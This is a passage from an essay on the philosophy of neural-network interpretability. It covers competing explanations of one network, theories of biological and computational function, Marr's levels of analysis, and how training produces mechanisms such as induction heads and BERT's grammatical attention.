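Two different explanations of the same network can both be correct. If they place the same variable in different groups of units, the network may hold two copies of it, and a full explanation would include both. Two algorithms can also describe the same network at different levels of detail. Even when two algorithms have different intermediate steps, a network with spare units may carry out both.

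Other explanations conflict, but experiments can settle many of these conflicts. The two-step network and the system with the unused unit always give the same answers. For the input (1,1,0,1), changing *h*₁ from 0 to 1 in the two-step network changes its answer from "no" to "yes", whereas changing *d*₁ alone never changes the other system's answer. This difference disappears only if we accept the change of coordinates that turns one system into the other. Which algorithm a network runs therefore depends partly on which parts we treat as its real working parts.

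Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not need to be unique if it helps people predict and control a network. This is reasonable for some purposes. Someone who only wants to lower the tens digit of Llama's answers could use the false carry variable. But they would wrongly predict what happens when the variable is removed, and they would have no reason to trust that it explains why the model adds correctly.

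Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) take a stricter view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, arguing that a network has a single underlying explanation, namely the computations it performs on its learned representations. Other explanations are faithful to the extent that their intermediate steps match the network's activations layer by layer, so explanations that predict the same outputs can differ in faithfulness. This correctly excludes an explanation that gets only the answers right. But comparing an algorithm's steps with activations requires a translation between them, and the definition doesn't determine which translations are acceptable. A unique explanation may exist, but high accuracy under one translation isn't enough to establish that a researcher has found it. The researcher also needs to show that plausible rivals fail on the same network,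 and that the same method fails on a network that hasn't learned the task.

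## How a mechanism works and why it has its function

Someone who learns that a network compares two pairs of objects in two steps may still ask why it does that. They might want to know how its parts carry out the steps, what one part contributes, why that part is there, or why working in two steps suits the task. Answering one of these questions may not help answer the others. Philosophers have distinguished them mostly by using organs such as the heart as examples.

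### Four questions about one part

The heart pumps blood and also makes a sound as its valves close. An explanation of how the heart works covers both effects, but most people would say the heart is for pumping and the sound is a by-product.

The early edge filters in InceptionV1 also have more than one effect. They help the network recognise dogs, and running them warms the chip. A formula known as a Gabor function approximates the weights of many such filters:

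weight at (*x*, *y*) = exp(−(*x*² + *y*²)/2) × sin(2π*f*(*x* cos *θ* + *y* sin *θ*)).

Here *x* and *y* are distances from the filter's centre, *θ* sets its orientation, and *f* sets how closely its stripes are spaced. If *θ* is 0 and *f* is 0.25, the weight is 0.61 one unit to the right of the centre and −0.61 one unit to the left. The contributions from these two positions cancel out in an evenly lit patch, but not at a vertical edge.

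| Question | Heart | Edge filter |
|---|---|---|
| How does it work? | Chambers contract in order and valves stop backflow | Weights of opposite sign on the two sides give a large total at an edge |
| What does it contribute? | It keeps blood moving round the body | Later units use its output to detect lines and curves |
| Why is it there? | Pumping helped earlier animals survive and reproduce | Training moved the weights in the direction that lowered the loss |
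| Why does this suit the task? | Oxygen diffuses too slowly to reach distant tissue without a pump | The outlines of objects stay much the same when the lighting changes |

A constitutive explanation covers how the filter works, and an etiological one covers how it came to be there. What the filter contributes depends on the rest of the network, since it would contribute nothing if no later unit used its output. Whether it suits the task depends on what photographs are like. Similarly, a large animal needs a pump, however it came to have one, because oxygen takes several minutes to diffuse a millimetre through water and about a hundred times as long to diffuse a centimetre.

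### Function as a role in a system

The word "function" can refer to what a part contributes or to the reason it is there. In *Functional Analysis*, Cummins (1975) attacked the assumption, which he found in almost all philosophical writing on the subject, that we state a thing's function to explain why it is there. Carl Hempel had already noticed that we can't deduce the presence of a heart from the circulation of blood, because an artificial pump could do the same job. Cummins pointed out that limiting the deduction to normal circumstances might work for hearts but fails for kidneys. A person's left kidney has the function of removing waste from the blood, even though the right one could normally do this alone.

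Even a valid deduction wouldn't explain why an animal has a heart, because the circulation of its blood didn't cause the heart to exist. Cummins accepted that a function can explain the presence of something that people made. A sundial has an upright pointer because its maker wanted a shadow that would show the time. But suppose the "pointer" is a piece of stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic. Even if local people have told the time by it for centuries, its shadow doesn't explain how the stone got there.

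Cummins concluded that functions explain the behaviour of the larger system. We mention the heart's pumping to explain how blood circulates, however hearts originated. Craver's *Role functions, mechanisms, and hierarchy* combined this idea with the new mechanists' account of organisation. In his version, describing a part's function means describing how its activity fits into a mechanism in space, time and causal order. Path patching provides evidence of function in this sense because it shows which later parts of a network a head affects.

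On this account, almost anything can have a function. The heart's sound has one in the system of a patient, a doctor and a stethoscope. In myasthenia gravis, antibodies attack receptors on the muscles and the muscles weaken. A researcher explaining the weakness could say that the receptors have the function of contributing to it. Many philosophers think the account therefore fails to distinguish what a part is for from what it merely does.

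### Function as the reason something is there

In 1973 Larry Wright proposed a definition that distinguishes a thing's function from its other effects. The function of *X* is *Y* if *X* is there because it does *Y*, and *Y* is a result of *X* being there. Hearts are there because they pump blood, not because they make a sound. Godfrey-Smith sees the distinction between a function and an effect that is useful only by accident as central to Wright's analysis.

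Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed the idea for biology by identifying a trait's function with the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Their theory avoids Cummins's complaint about causes because the pumping of ancestral hearts helped bring today's hearts into existence, even though a heart's own pumping did not.

The theory also allows for malfunction. A heart too badly formed to pump still has the function of pumping, because natural selection favoured earlier hearts for that effect. If a function is just a capacity that contributes to a system, a heart that can't pump seems not to have that function, so it is harder to say that anything has gone wrong. Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* extends the point to devices that derive their functions from whatever produced them. A producer working under abnormal conditions may make a device that can't do its job.

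Critics object that William Harvey described the heart's function in the seventeenth century without knowing anything about natural selection. Neander replied that she was analysing how modern biologists use the term "function", which may differ from what Harvey meant. Critics also object that the first heart would have had no function, because selection had not yet favoured any heart for pumping. Defenders can accept this, though this is an odd result if the first heart kept its owner alive.

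It can also be unclear which effect selection favoured. A frog snaps at small moving dots, and in its pond nearly all of these are flies. We can describe its ancestors' visual system as detecting dots or as detecting flies, and either description fits how well they ate. In an imagined pond where many of the dots weren't flies, a frog that tracked flies would eat better than one that tracked dots, which suggests that the function is to detect flies. But this test depends on imagined ponds as well as on what happened to the frog's ancestors.

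Other accounts allow for malfunction without relying on history. In *Mechanistic Explanations and Teleological Functions*, Rubner takes an item's function to be a typical way that items of its type contribute to a system's activity. On this view, a heart that can't pump is defective because hearts typically pump. *Teleological Functions* (2021) defends a goal-contribution account, on which a part's function is what it contributes to a goal of the organism.

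A trained network fits each of these theories imperfectly. An edge filter has no ancestors that reproduced, but Wright's definition doesn't require any, so the filter could have a function if training kept and strengthened its weights because an earlier version of them lowered the loss. On Millikan's account, it could also derive a function from the training program. Either claim needs evidence about how training shaped that filter, whereas researchers can test its causal role in the finished network.

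### Functions and the investigator's interests

Craver later argued, more radically, that functions depend partly on what investigators want to understand. His example was neurotransmitters, the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells. Textbooks list six criteria for calling a chemical a neurotransmitter. For example, the sending cell must make it and release enough of it to affect the receiving cell, and something must then clear it away. None of the criteria concerns evolution, so a chemical that met them all would be a neurotransmitter even if it were there by chance.

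Medical researchers also describe the functions of parts in cancer and cell death, although natural selection hardly favoured those effects. Engineers who connect a robotic arm to the brain look for signals they can use, whether or not the signals evolved for a similar purpose. Craver concluded that people choose which behaviour of a system matters, and that the functions of its parts depend on this choice.

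He also denied that evolution can supply a standard for how things ought to work. Waves sort the sand on a beach by size, but we don't think a grain in the wrong place has failed at anything. Selection similarly explains why hearts that pump are common, but to conclude that a heart ought to pump, we have to add that it is good for the animal to live.

Craver thinks it is a matter of fact whether a part affects the behaviour investigators have chosen, so they can't assign any function they like. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that if functions determine what counts as a part of a mechanism, and functions depend on our interests, then the levels of mechanisms depend on our interests too. In that case, Craver can't treat those levels as simply given by the world. He could accept a mild form of this conclusion, in which our interests select the phenomenon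 and the causal facts then determine which parts are relevant. Claims about levels could still be true or false, but this wouldn't establish a single hierarchy that is independent of the questions we ask.

### Marr's levels

In his 1982 book *Vision*, the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of analysis for a system that processes information. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that computation is appropriate. The algorithmic level covers the steps the system follows, and the implementational level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps.

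One of Marr's examples was a supermarket cash register, which computes a sum. He explained why it adds by looking at what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the items shouldn't matter, and paying for the goods in two piles should cost the same as paying for them together. Addition meets these conditions, but multiplication doesn't, because a single free item would make the whole bill zero. This explanation leaves open whether the register works with gears or electronics, and who designed it.

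Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applied Marr's scheme to machine learning by separating questions about what, why, how and where. He imagined a system that takes a loan applicant's income, date of birth and address and gives a risk score of 0.794:

- **What** does it do? It gives a particular score for each combination of inputs.
- **Why** does it do that? Its scores track a regularity in the world, such as a relation between people's incomes and whether they repay their loans.
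- **How** does it do it? It goes through intermediate steps, perhaps by sorting applicants into categories that nobody programmed.
- **Where** does this happen? Certain physical components store and process the data.

People need to know different things about a system depending on their role. A bank clerk who enters the data has to know what the system does with it. A rejected applicant or a regulator wants to know why it does this, in case it links risk to a foreign place of birth. An engineer who has to repair the system needs to know how it works. Others need to know where it runs, which can mean a piece of hardware or, for someone worried about privacy law, the country that hardware is in. Naming an attention head doesn't answer this last question, because the same head can run on many different chips.

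Zednik emphasised that answering a why-question means looking at the environment more than inside the system. He used a well-known, probably apocryphal story about a network that learned to distinguish enemy tanks from friendly ones. All the photographs of enemy tanks had cloudy skies, and all the photographs of friendly tanks had sunny skies. The network classified the photographs correctly, but by tracking the weather.

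### Fit and history

Marr's why-question is about how a system's computation relates to its task or environment. The historical question is about the events that produced the system. The answers often go together, because natural selection, training and human designers all tend to produce systems that fit their task or environment, but either answer can be true without the other.

If someone entered the loan system's weights by accident, its scores would match people's ability to repay just as well. The answer to Marr's question would be the same, even though the system's history would be completely different. Similarly, the shadow of Cummins's fallen stone is well suited to telling the time, although nothing put the stone there for that purpose. Conversely, if an army used the tank network on new photographs, its training would still explain why it responded to clouds, but clouds would no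 longer be related to which side a tank was on.

Zednik lets "environment" mean either where a system learned or where people use it. The tank network's computation is appropriate in one of these environments but not the other, so a claim that a computation is appropriate has to specify the environment. Chirimuuta's explanation of normalisation in terms of efficiency also concerns fit. It becomes historical only with added evidence that evolution or learning favoured the circuits because they were efficient.

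### Goals and constraints as explanations

Cao and Yamins try to connect fit and history. They argue that we can understand a system through the constraints that shaped it, even when its mechanism is too complicated for anyone to follow. The Gabor formula makes edge filters easy to understand, because we can see without running a model what would happen if we removed the vertical ones. Cao and Yamins doubt that such a short formula exists for a deep network or for most of the brain.

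But we may still be able to explain why a system has its features. In 1996 Olshausen and Field trained a small network to transmit images accurately while keeping its total activity low. It developed filters much like those in the Gabor formula and those of cells in the primary visual cortex, although nobody had built them in. These two competing goals may therefore explain why the cortex has such cells.

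Cao and Yamins extend this reasoning to deep networks that recognise objects. Researchers choose a network's architecture, objective and learning rule, which correspond roughly to an animal's anatomy, the goals that affect its survival, and the processes of evolution and learning. Some networks trained only to label photographs predicted neural activity in monkeys better than untrained networks, earlier models or layers corresponding to other brain areas did. Cao and Yamins argue that this success would be a remarkable coincidence unless the task and the architecture constrained the networks and the brain in similar ways.

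These controls are good evidence that the task matters, but weaker evidence that the mechanisms are the same. Cao and Yamins also list ways a constraint-based explanation can fail. A feature may result from chance or from limits on how an animal can develop, or several solutions may have been possible even though only one arose.

Cao and Yamins's argument relies on what they call the contravariance principle. Task A is harder than task B if every system that solves A also solves B, so a harder task never has more solutions than an easier one. They call this a tautology but draw practical advice from it. They advise researchers who want a network to resemble the brain to train it on a difficult, realistic task from the start, and to make it only just large enough to succeed. A great many networks can do an easy task, such as distinguishing two simple shapes on a grey background, and most of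 them will have little in common with a visual system.

However, a smaller set of solutions isn't always more uniform. Suppose 100 networks solve an easy task, 90 by one method and 10 by another. If two networks are picked at random (with the same one allowed twice), the chance that they use the same method is 0.9² + 0.1², or 82 per cent. If a harder task excludes 85 of the 90 and none of the 10, only 15 networks are left, but the chance of a shared method falls to about 56 per cent. The tautology therefore doesn't establish that systems which solve harder tasks will be more alike, because that depends on which solutions the extra difficulty removes.

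### Different mechanisms for one task

The Clock and Pizza formulas both give the right answer to every addition problem modulo 59. If a network must also be equally confident about every pair of numbers, only the Clock formula of the two works, because the Pizza formula's score depends on the difference between the numbers. The stricter task therefore leaves fewer methods. The influence of attention on the method also fits Cao and Yamins's view that the task and the architecture together constrain the solution. However, trained networks may differ less than the two formulas do.

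More than one method can also work on a harder task. Zednik describes a 2018 study by Hupkes and colleagues of networks that read expressions such as 5 − ((2 − 3) + 7) from left to right. A network could work out each bracket once it closes, which gives 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1. Or it could keep a running total and change the signs as needed, which gives 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1. A network that had memorised answers would fail on longer expressions, but both of these methods would still work.

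The methods differ in what a network should store partway through. Just after the 3, it should hold −1 if it works bracket by bracket, and 6 if it keeps a running total. Hupkes and colleagues trained probes to predict these values from the networks' activations, and the results fitted the running total better. Since they only used probes, we don't know whether the networks relied on this information.

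Méloux and colleagues searched small networks and found fewer explanations for those with narrower layers or, up to a point, more tasks. This gives the principle some indirect support, but they counted different explanations of the same network, not different networks that could do the task.

Fins evolved separately in several groups of animals because there are few good ways to push against water. There may also be few good ways to recognise objects, which gives researchers a reason to look for mechanisms that neural networks and brains share. They would still have to compare the mechanisms in each to find out whether any are shared.

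### Whether the questions are independent

How a mechanism works, how it arose and what it is for appear to be independent questions. Harvey discovered how the heart pumps without knowing how hearts evolved, and many people know what a calculator is for without knowing how it adds. Similarly, engineers choose a network's training objective before there are any trained mechanisms to examine, and researchers can trace a circuit in a downloaded model without any record of its training.

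Anyone who explains how a mechanism works has already chosen which phenomenon to explain. InceptionV1 heats its chip as reliably as it labels photographs, but researchers have published circuits for the labelling and not the heating. Researchers also name parts after their jobs, as with "valve", "edge detector" and "name mover". From this, some philosophers infer that a biological mechanism must serve a function in the historical sense.

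That conclusion is too strong. Researchers study the mechanism by which cancer spreads, even though natural selection didn't favour the cells' parts for spreading cancer. Researchers need an interest in some capacity to choose a phenomenon, and they need to know a part's role in that capacity to name the part after its job. They don't need to know the part's history for either.

Calling an output an error requires a standard for what the output should be. An output can fail to meet that standard even when no part has broken. GPT-2 often gives the wrong name when both names in the sentence occur twice, probably because the heads that detect repetition are doing what they usually do. A reader counts the answer as wrong because of what the sentence means. A torn heart valve, by contrast, no longer does what valves usually do.

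Standards can also conflict. The tank network matched the labels on all its training photographs but served the army's purposes badly. We could describe every step of its mechanism, from clouds to the answer "enemy", without learning which standard to apply.

### A network that almost runs an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues raise a puzzle about errors inside a network, starting from the view that an internal state represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the state can misrepresent the property. In the two-step algorithm, *B*₂ carries information about whether the second pair of objects match, and the algorithm uses that information to reach an answer. If an experimenter sets *B*₂ to "different" while the objects are the same, *B*₂ misrepresents them.

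Suppose a trained network handles ten shapes and nearly always follows this algorithm. But when the second pair is a square followed by a circle, its hidden units enter the state that normally corresponds to a match, and the final answer is wrong. There are 100 possible second pairs, so this happens for 1 per cent of the possible inputs. It seems natural to say that the network runs the two-step algorithm and misrepresents the square and the circle as the same.

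But we can also describe the network using a new variable that is 1 if the second pair match *or* are a square followed by a circle. The network runs the algorithm with this variable perfectly, so under Geiger and colleagues' strict definition it implements that algorithm and not the original one. If we always preferred the more accurate description, we could redescribe every mistake as the correct running of some stranger algorithm, and nothing inside a network would ever misrepresent anything.

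Geiger and colleagues suggest two reasons for preferring the original algorithm. It is simpler, and simpler algorithms may better predict what a system will do in new cases. The larger system may also tend to correct the answer, in which case the original algorithm describes what the network is moving toward.

Simplicity helps when there are ten shapes, because "the same, or a square followed by a circle" looks contrived. But if the objects can only be 0 or 1 and the network treats 0 followed by 1 as a match, the new variable is 1 whenever *A*₃ is not greater than *A*₄, which is about as simple as checking whether they are equal. The network would give wrong answers for a quarter of all inputs, and we couldn't tell from simplicity alone that they were wrong.

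A tendency toward correction is better evidence, but a network with fixed weights does not tend to correct itself. If its owners retrain it whenever it confuses a square with a circle, the correction comes from the larger system that includes them, and there may be no correction if they never notice the mistake.

Theories of function differ on this case. If training shaped the hidden units because they distinguished matching pairs from different ones, a selected-effects theorist can say that they misrepresent the square and the circle. But if a square never came before a circle in the training data, "the same" and "the same, or a square followed by a circle" would have produced exactly the same loss. The training history alone then can't settle which of the two the units represent, as with the frog's dots and flies. For Cummins, the answer depends on which capacity we are analysing. The units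 fail to do their part if we are explaining how a system solves the intended task, but not if we are explaining how this network produces its actual answers. Craver would add that we choose which of these capacities to explain.

The choice of description doesn't change how the network works. On either description, a square followed by a circle puts the hidden units into the same state, and that state leads to the same answer. An engineer would need to know the intended task to tell that the network needs repair, and would need the description with the exception to find where the answer goes wrong.

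## Training as the source of a network's mechanisms

The attention heads that help GPT-2 complete a sentence with "Mary" formed during training without anyone designing them, so an etiological explanation of them has to describe that training. Researchers can study a network's history more thoroughly than biologists can study a heart's, because they can retrain the network with one thing changed. Such experiments have also changed some beliefs about how trained networks work.

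### Conditions and paths

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists four ingredients of training. The architecture limits which computations the network can carry out, and the data are the examples it learns from. The task is the loss that training has to lower. The learning rule is gradient descent, together with the random starting weights and settings such as the step size. Engineers can record all of this, along with every weight at every step, but the process is still hard to explain because so many quantities interact.

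Two runs can share all these conditions except the random seed, which fixes the starting weights and often the order of the data, and still develop differently. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) reports a training run that ended with a different circuit from the others. The resulting network was about as accurate, but its specialised attention was in the first layer instead of the second. The data and the objective explain why all these networks learned to handle brackets, but to explain why this one used its first layer, we would have to trace how its weights changed during training.

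Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that questions about data are ambiguous in a similar way. Someone who asks which examples caused a behaviour may want to know what would usually happen if engineers reshuffled the data and trained again, or how each example affected this particular network, given when it appeared in training. The two questions can have different answers because examples from late in training tend to have more influence on the finished network.

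### Pleasing stories and useful analyses

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra criticised research that examines only finished networks. Without knowing how a system developed, she argued, "it is difficult to distinguish a pleasing story from a useful analysis". Her example was the cuckoo, which lays its eggs in other birds' nests. For centuries, Europeans thought the nesting bird was showing hospitality to an honoured guest. Darwin's work on birds that lay this way made that hard to believe.

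Saphra had nearly made this mistake herself. She and her coauthors trained text classifiers many times with different seeds. The classifiers fell into clusters, and a classifier's cluster predicted how it would treat unfamiliar text. The researchers suspected that each run had become trapped in one of several basins, which are regions of low loss surrounded by higher loss. But the finished classifiers were equally consistent with the possibility that one cluster contained slower runs that would join the other if training continued.

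To find out, they looked at checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved during training. Classifiers near the centre of either cluster became more strongly connected to the rest of that cluster as training went on, so runs could become trapped. Some other classifiers moved to the better cluster.

Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia’s Egg* explains how even intervening on a finished network can mislead researchers. A part may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, because it helped early in training but the network later stopped relying on it. Removing it may still do damage. If an old part adds 3 to some total and a later part has learned to subtract 3, their effects cancel, but ablating either one shifts the total by 3. Researchers can also make the opposite mistake, since a part that now does nothing may have been essential for reaching the final solution. Saphra compares such a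 part to webbing that evolves for gliding before an animal has wings.

The bird in the title, the prinia, lays eggs with markings that differ from one female to another. These markings help it recognise its own eggs among those of the parasitic cuckoo finch, though scientists first assumed they were camouflage. Some of the best evidence comes from birds of this kind that spread to islands without such parasites, where their descendants gradually lost the elaborate markings. The equivalent test for a network is to change the training conditions and see whether the structure still forms.

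In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, Saphra gave an example of a structure that may be vestigial. Some neurons in image classifiers respond strongly to only one class, such as cats, and look essential for recognising it. But when researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, the classifiers did better. Biderman and colleagues, who include Saphra, cite a 2023 study that explained this by showing that the neurons were left over from early training. The experiment shows that a classifier can do without these neurons, but not that every such neuron is idle in a classifier that has them, because a network that never had them may have learned to use something else.

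### Suppressing a pattern of attention

Saphra's main test case comes from BERT, which learns by predicting hidden tokens in a text. Some of BERT's attention heads connect words that belong together grammatically. For example, to predict "nests" in "builds ugly nests", one head might attend to "ugly" and another to "builds". Removing such heads from a trained network did more damage than removing others. Yet across 25 separately trained versions of BERT, Saphra and her coauthors found no significant correlation between how well attention followed grammar and how well the model predicted text or judged grammar.

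In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) therefore trained BERT from scratch. The attention pattern appeared abruptly after about 20,000 steps, and the loss fell steeply over roughly the next 10,000. Just after the pattern levelled off, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. The order was the same for all three random seeds.

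An order of events doesn't establish a cause, so the researchers also changed the loss:

new loss = prediction loss + *λ* × sum of *γ* over all grammatically connected pairs of words,

where *γ* is the strongest attention weight between the two words. A positive *λ* discourages the pattern, and a negative one encourages it. If a passage has 400 such pairs with an average *γ* of 0.5, a *λ* of 0.001 adds 0.2 to the loss, which is enough to matter when the prediction loss is about 2. The results after 100,000 steps were as follows.

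| Attention pattern | Prediction loss | Accuracy on grammar | Average on other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Encouraged throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 | 0.69 |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

Suppressing the pattern throughout training prevented the jump in grammatical ability, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the ability needs the pattern to develop. But the suppressed model still scored above the 0.5 accuracy expected from guessing, so it learned a fair amount of grammar. The penalty used to suppress the pattern also discouraged every head from moving information directly between connected words, for any purpose. The model may therefore have done worse because it lacked that information rather than because it lacked specialised heads.

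The timing of the penalty also mattered. Without the pattern, the model began to improve by some other strategy at around step 6,000. If the researchers lifted the penalty well before then, the pattern appeared as usual and the model did slightly better than ordinary BERT, but this advantage faded with longer training. Lifting the penalty in the middle of the change produced the worst models. If they lifted it afterwards, the pattern never appeared suddenly as it usually does, but the damage to performance was limited. It seems that BERT needs the pattern to learn grammar in its normal way but can learn some of the same abilities in another way.

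### How induction heads form

Induction heads, which predict that whatever followed the first "Ada" in a text will also follow the second, have the best-documented history of any mechanism in language models. Researchers usually test for them with a sequence of random tokens repeated once, so that word meanings can't help. A head that spread its attention evenly over 128 tokens would give about 0.008 of it to the token that followed the earlier occurrence, while an induction head may give that token more than 0.3.

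In 2022 researchers at Anthropic found that these heads form abruptly, early in training, just as models get better at in-context learning (using earlier text to predict later text). To find which training examples were responsible, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, estimated how much each example pushed a head's weights toward a higher score on the test for induction. Suppose that raising one weight by 1 would lower the loss on an example by 2 and raise the head's score by 3. A training step of size 0.01 on that example then raises the weight by 0.02 and the score by 0.06. The full method adds up these effects over all the head's weights and corrects for how the weights interact.

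The most influential examples were highly repetitive, such as computer markup or the letters "Aczg" over and over. When the researchers retrained small Pythia models, deleting these examples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed the heads or held them back, and duplicating them made the heads form sooner. Deleting or duplicating random examples had no such effect. But the heads ended up about equally strong in every case, and their scores rose noticeably even when the researchers ignored a random 95 per cent of the examples. So the repetitive examples affect when induction heads form much more than whether they form. Repetition is so common in text that almost any large sample contains examples that favour learning them.

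In-context learning improved or worsened along with the heads. Chen, Luo and Pan take this as direct causal evidence that the heads produce in-context learning. However, repetitive text might also improve in-context learning in some other way, and then the two would change together even if the heads contributed little. Ruling this out would require changing the heads without changing the data.

The same data can also have opposite effects at different times. In *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025), induction heads normally formed at about step 7,000. When the researchers gave more weight during a critical period to tokens that fit the induction pattern, the heads formed as early as step 5,000. Doing this too early delayed the heads or prevented them from forming. A list of influential examples is therefore an incomplete explanation unless it includes when they had their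 effect.

The newest experiment varies both the seeds and the early training data. In *What Survives the Reset*, Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026) trained models with 144 attention heads in two stages. The first stage used English, German or Turkish text, sequences of word classes such as "noun" and "verb", or an artificial language of brackets. They then replaced everything tied to the first vocabulary and trained the models on new English text. Other models skipped the first stage.

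Three runs that skipped the first stage, training on English, all formed induction heads. They started from the same random weights, apart from those tied to the vocabulary, but their heads were in twelve different places, none shared between runs. Another three runs started from a single English-trained model, and their induction heads were in only four places in total. Three of those places were the same in every run, and these were where heads had formed in the first stage.

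To test whether these heads caused the English-trained model's advantage, the researchers copied its first layer and six heads (four induction heads and two that attend to the previous token) into a random network. After 30 million words of further training, this network had 79 per cent of the full model's advantage, compared with 37 per cent with six random heads instead. Randomising the first layer and the same six heads in the English-trained model left only 6 per cent of the advantage. The advantage mostly disappeared once ordinary models formed their own induction heads, after about 15 to 30 million words. After 300 million words, the artificial language was better preparation than English.

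Some features of a network depend less on the seed than these positions do. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four training runs and found that their large-scale internal structure was very similar. Researchers who average over seeds should therefore say which features they want to explain. For example, the seed is needed to explain why a particular head became an induction head, but not why language models have induction heads at all.

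### Whether training is a kind of selection

"Nothing makes sense in AI," Saphra told Quanta, "except in the light of stochastic gradient descent". She was adapting a famous remark about biology and evolution by the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky. In *Circuit design in biology and machine learning*, Frank says Dobzhansky's remark leaves out how natural selection learns by trial and error. Whether the comparison between evolution and training holds depends on that process.

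Natural selection needs individuals that differ, pass on their traits and leave different numbers of offspring because of those traits. *Fruit of Preterition*, an essay that applies evolutionary theory to AI, gives the standard equation for a population in which each type reproduces at a constant rate:

new share of type *i* = old share × *wᵢ* / *w̄*,

where *wᵢ* is the average number of offspring for that type and *w̄* is the average for the whole population. If a type makes up 10 per cent of the population and has 1.2 offspring each while all the others have 1, *w̄* is 1.02 and the type's share rises to about 11.8 per cent.

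An ordinary training run has one network and no offspring. The program calculates which way to move each weight from the slope of the loss, rather than trying random variants and keeping the best. The examples vary from step to step, and each step starts with the weights left by the previous one. Selection in the full sense does happen when engineers train several networks and continue with copies of the best, but they are selecting among whole networks.

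One could still think of the circuits inside a single network as competitors. Suppose a circuit has two parts with strengths *u* and *v*, its output is *uv*, and the right output is 1. With a loss of ½(1 − *uv*)², each step of gradient descent gives

new *u* = *u* + *ηv*(1 − *uv*), new *v* = *v* + *ηu*(1 − *uv*).

Each part grows in proportion to the strength of the other, so if *v* is 0, *u* doesn't grow. If both start at 0.001 and *η* is 0.1, the output is only about 0.01 after 50 steps but about 0.85 after 80. The two parts of an induction circuit may form abruptly for a similar reason, because the copying head is of little use without the head that records the previous token.

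One circuit can also slow another's growth. If another circuit already supplies 0.9 of the output, the last factor becomes (0.1 − *uv*), and the new circuit initially grows only a tenth as fast. This could be why BERT's attention pattern failed to appear once the other strategy was in place.

The example has joint growth and competition, which are part of what people mean by selection, but nothing in it copies itself. It also differs from how biological individuals arise. According to *Fruit of Preterition*, a group of replicators becomes a unit of selection when it can keep out intruders, police cheats and suppress competition among its members. Gradient descent adjusts every weight by its effect on one shared loss, so a network has no clear counterpart to a gene that spreads while harming its carrier, and its circuits have no cheats to police.

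A more basic difficulty is saying what the competing units are. *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (CarolusRenniusVitellius, November 2026), a follow-up to that essay by the same writer, describes two ways circuits could arise. Training might "prune" most of a large stock of rudimentary circuits in the random starting weights, or circuits might "precipitate" out of weights that contained nothing like them. The theory's predictions depend on what counts as a circuit and what counts as its environment. CarolusRenniusVitellius had treated these as details to fill in later, but now regards them as the main problem and suggests working backwards by looking for things that training selects together.

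By this standard, *u* and *v* in the two-part example would count as one circuit. In a real network, it is less clear what counts as one circuit, because one head or neuron can contribute to many tasks. Selection cannot act separately on a circuit that shares most of its weights with others.

Another objection, from Pope (2023) in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, is that evolution is a bad analogy for training an AI system. Animals learn over billions of steps within their lifetimes, but most of this learning is lost when they die, and reproduction only slightly shifts the balance of traits in the next generation. In contrast, a network keeps the result of each training step and builds on it, much as an animal does within its lifetime.

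Training can explain why a part is there even if training isn't a form of selection. In the two-part example, *u* grew because a larger *uv* lowered the loss, which may give *u* a function in the selected-effects sense. But some parts may have no such history. *Fruit of Preterition* notes that most possible changes to a genome or a network's weights make almost no difference to how well the organism or network does. A structure can therefore survive simply because nothing removed it.

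### A mechanics of learning

The two-part circuit is the smallest example of a deep linear network, in which layers only multiply and add. Physicists and mathematicians can solve the equations for how such networks learn. Simon and colleagues count them among five kinds of evidence that a scientific theory of deep learning is emerging. The other kinds are:

- limits that simplify the mathematics, such as infinitely wide networks;
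- simple empirical laws, such as scaling curves;
- theories of how settings such as the step size affect training;
- behaviour that very different networks have in common.

They call the theory learning mechanics, by analogy with the branch of physics that studies how forces move objects. The gradient corresponds to the force and the weights to the object's position. They want the theory to start from the basic equations of training and make numerical predictions that experiments can check. It would mostly describe averages and other coarse quantities, as the physics of gases does. They compare mechanistic interpretability to biology, and expect it and learning mechanics to support each other.

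Such a theory might predict how suddenly a kind of circuit forms, or how its formation depends on the data, without predicting which head will implement it. This would not be a flaw if the head's position depends on the random seed. But the solvable cases are much simpler than language models, and nobody has yet derived a large model's induction circuit from its training equations.

Biderman and colleagues measure progress more practically, by whether researchers can predict a property of a network from its training conditions, then intervene when training is going wrong, and finally design training that reliably produces the properties they want. Engineers can already predict the loss, but they can seldom predict capabilities or biases. The experiments that sped up or delayed the formation of induction heads are interventions of this kind in small models. Biderman and colleagues warn that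 none of these abilities amounts to understanding, because someone could fit a curve to past runs, or find a good recipe by trying thousands, without knowing why the curve or recipe works.

Biderman and colleagues also answer people who doubt that the programme is needed. Engineers have made enormous progress by trial and error, and safety researchers often have to fix a finished model before anyone understands how its faults arose. Biderman and colleagues accept both points, but argue that such fixes often fail in new circumstances because the cause is still there. Their example is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which mostly drew white men when asked for a "CEO". OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' requests, which changed the pictures without changing the model.

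### When past and present roles differ

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes two reasons for studying training. Some researchers want to explain how mechanisms form and change. Others use changes between checkpoints as evidence about how a network works, which is riskier because a part's role can change during training.

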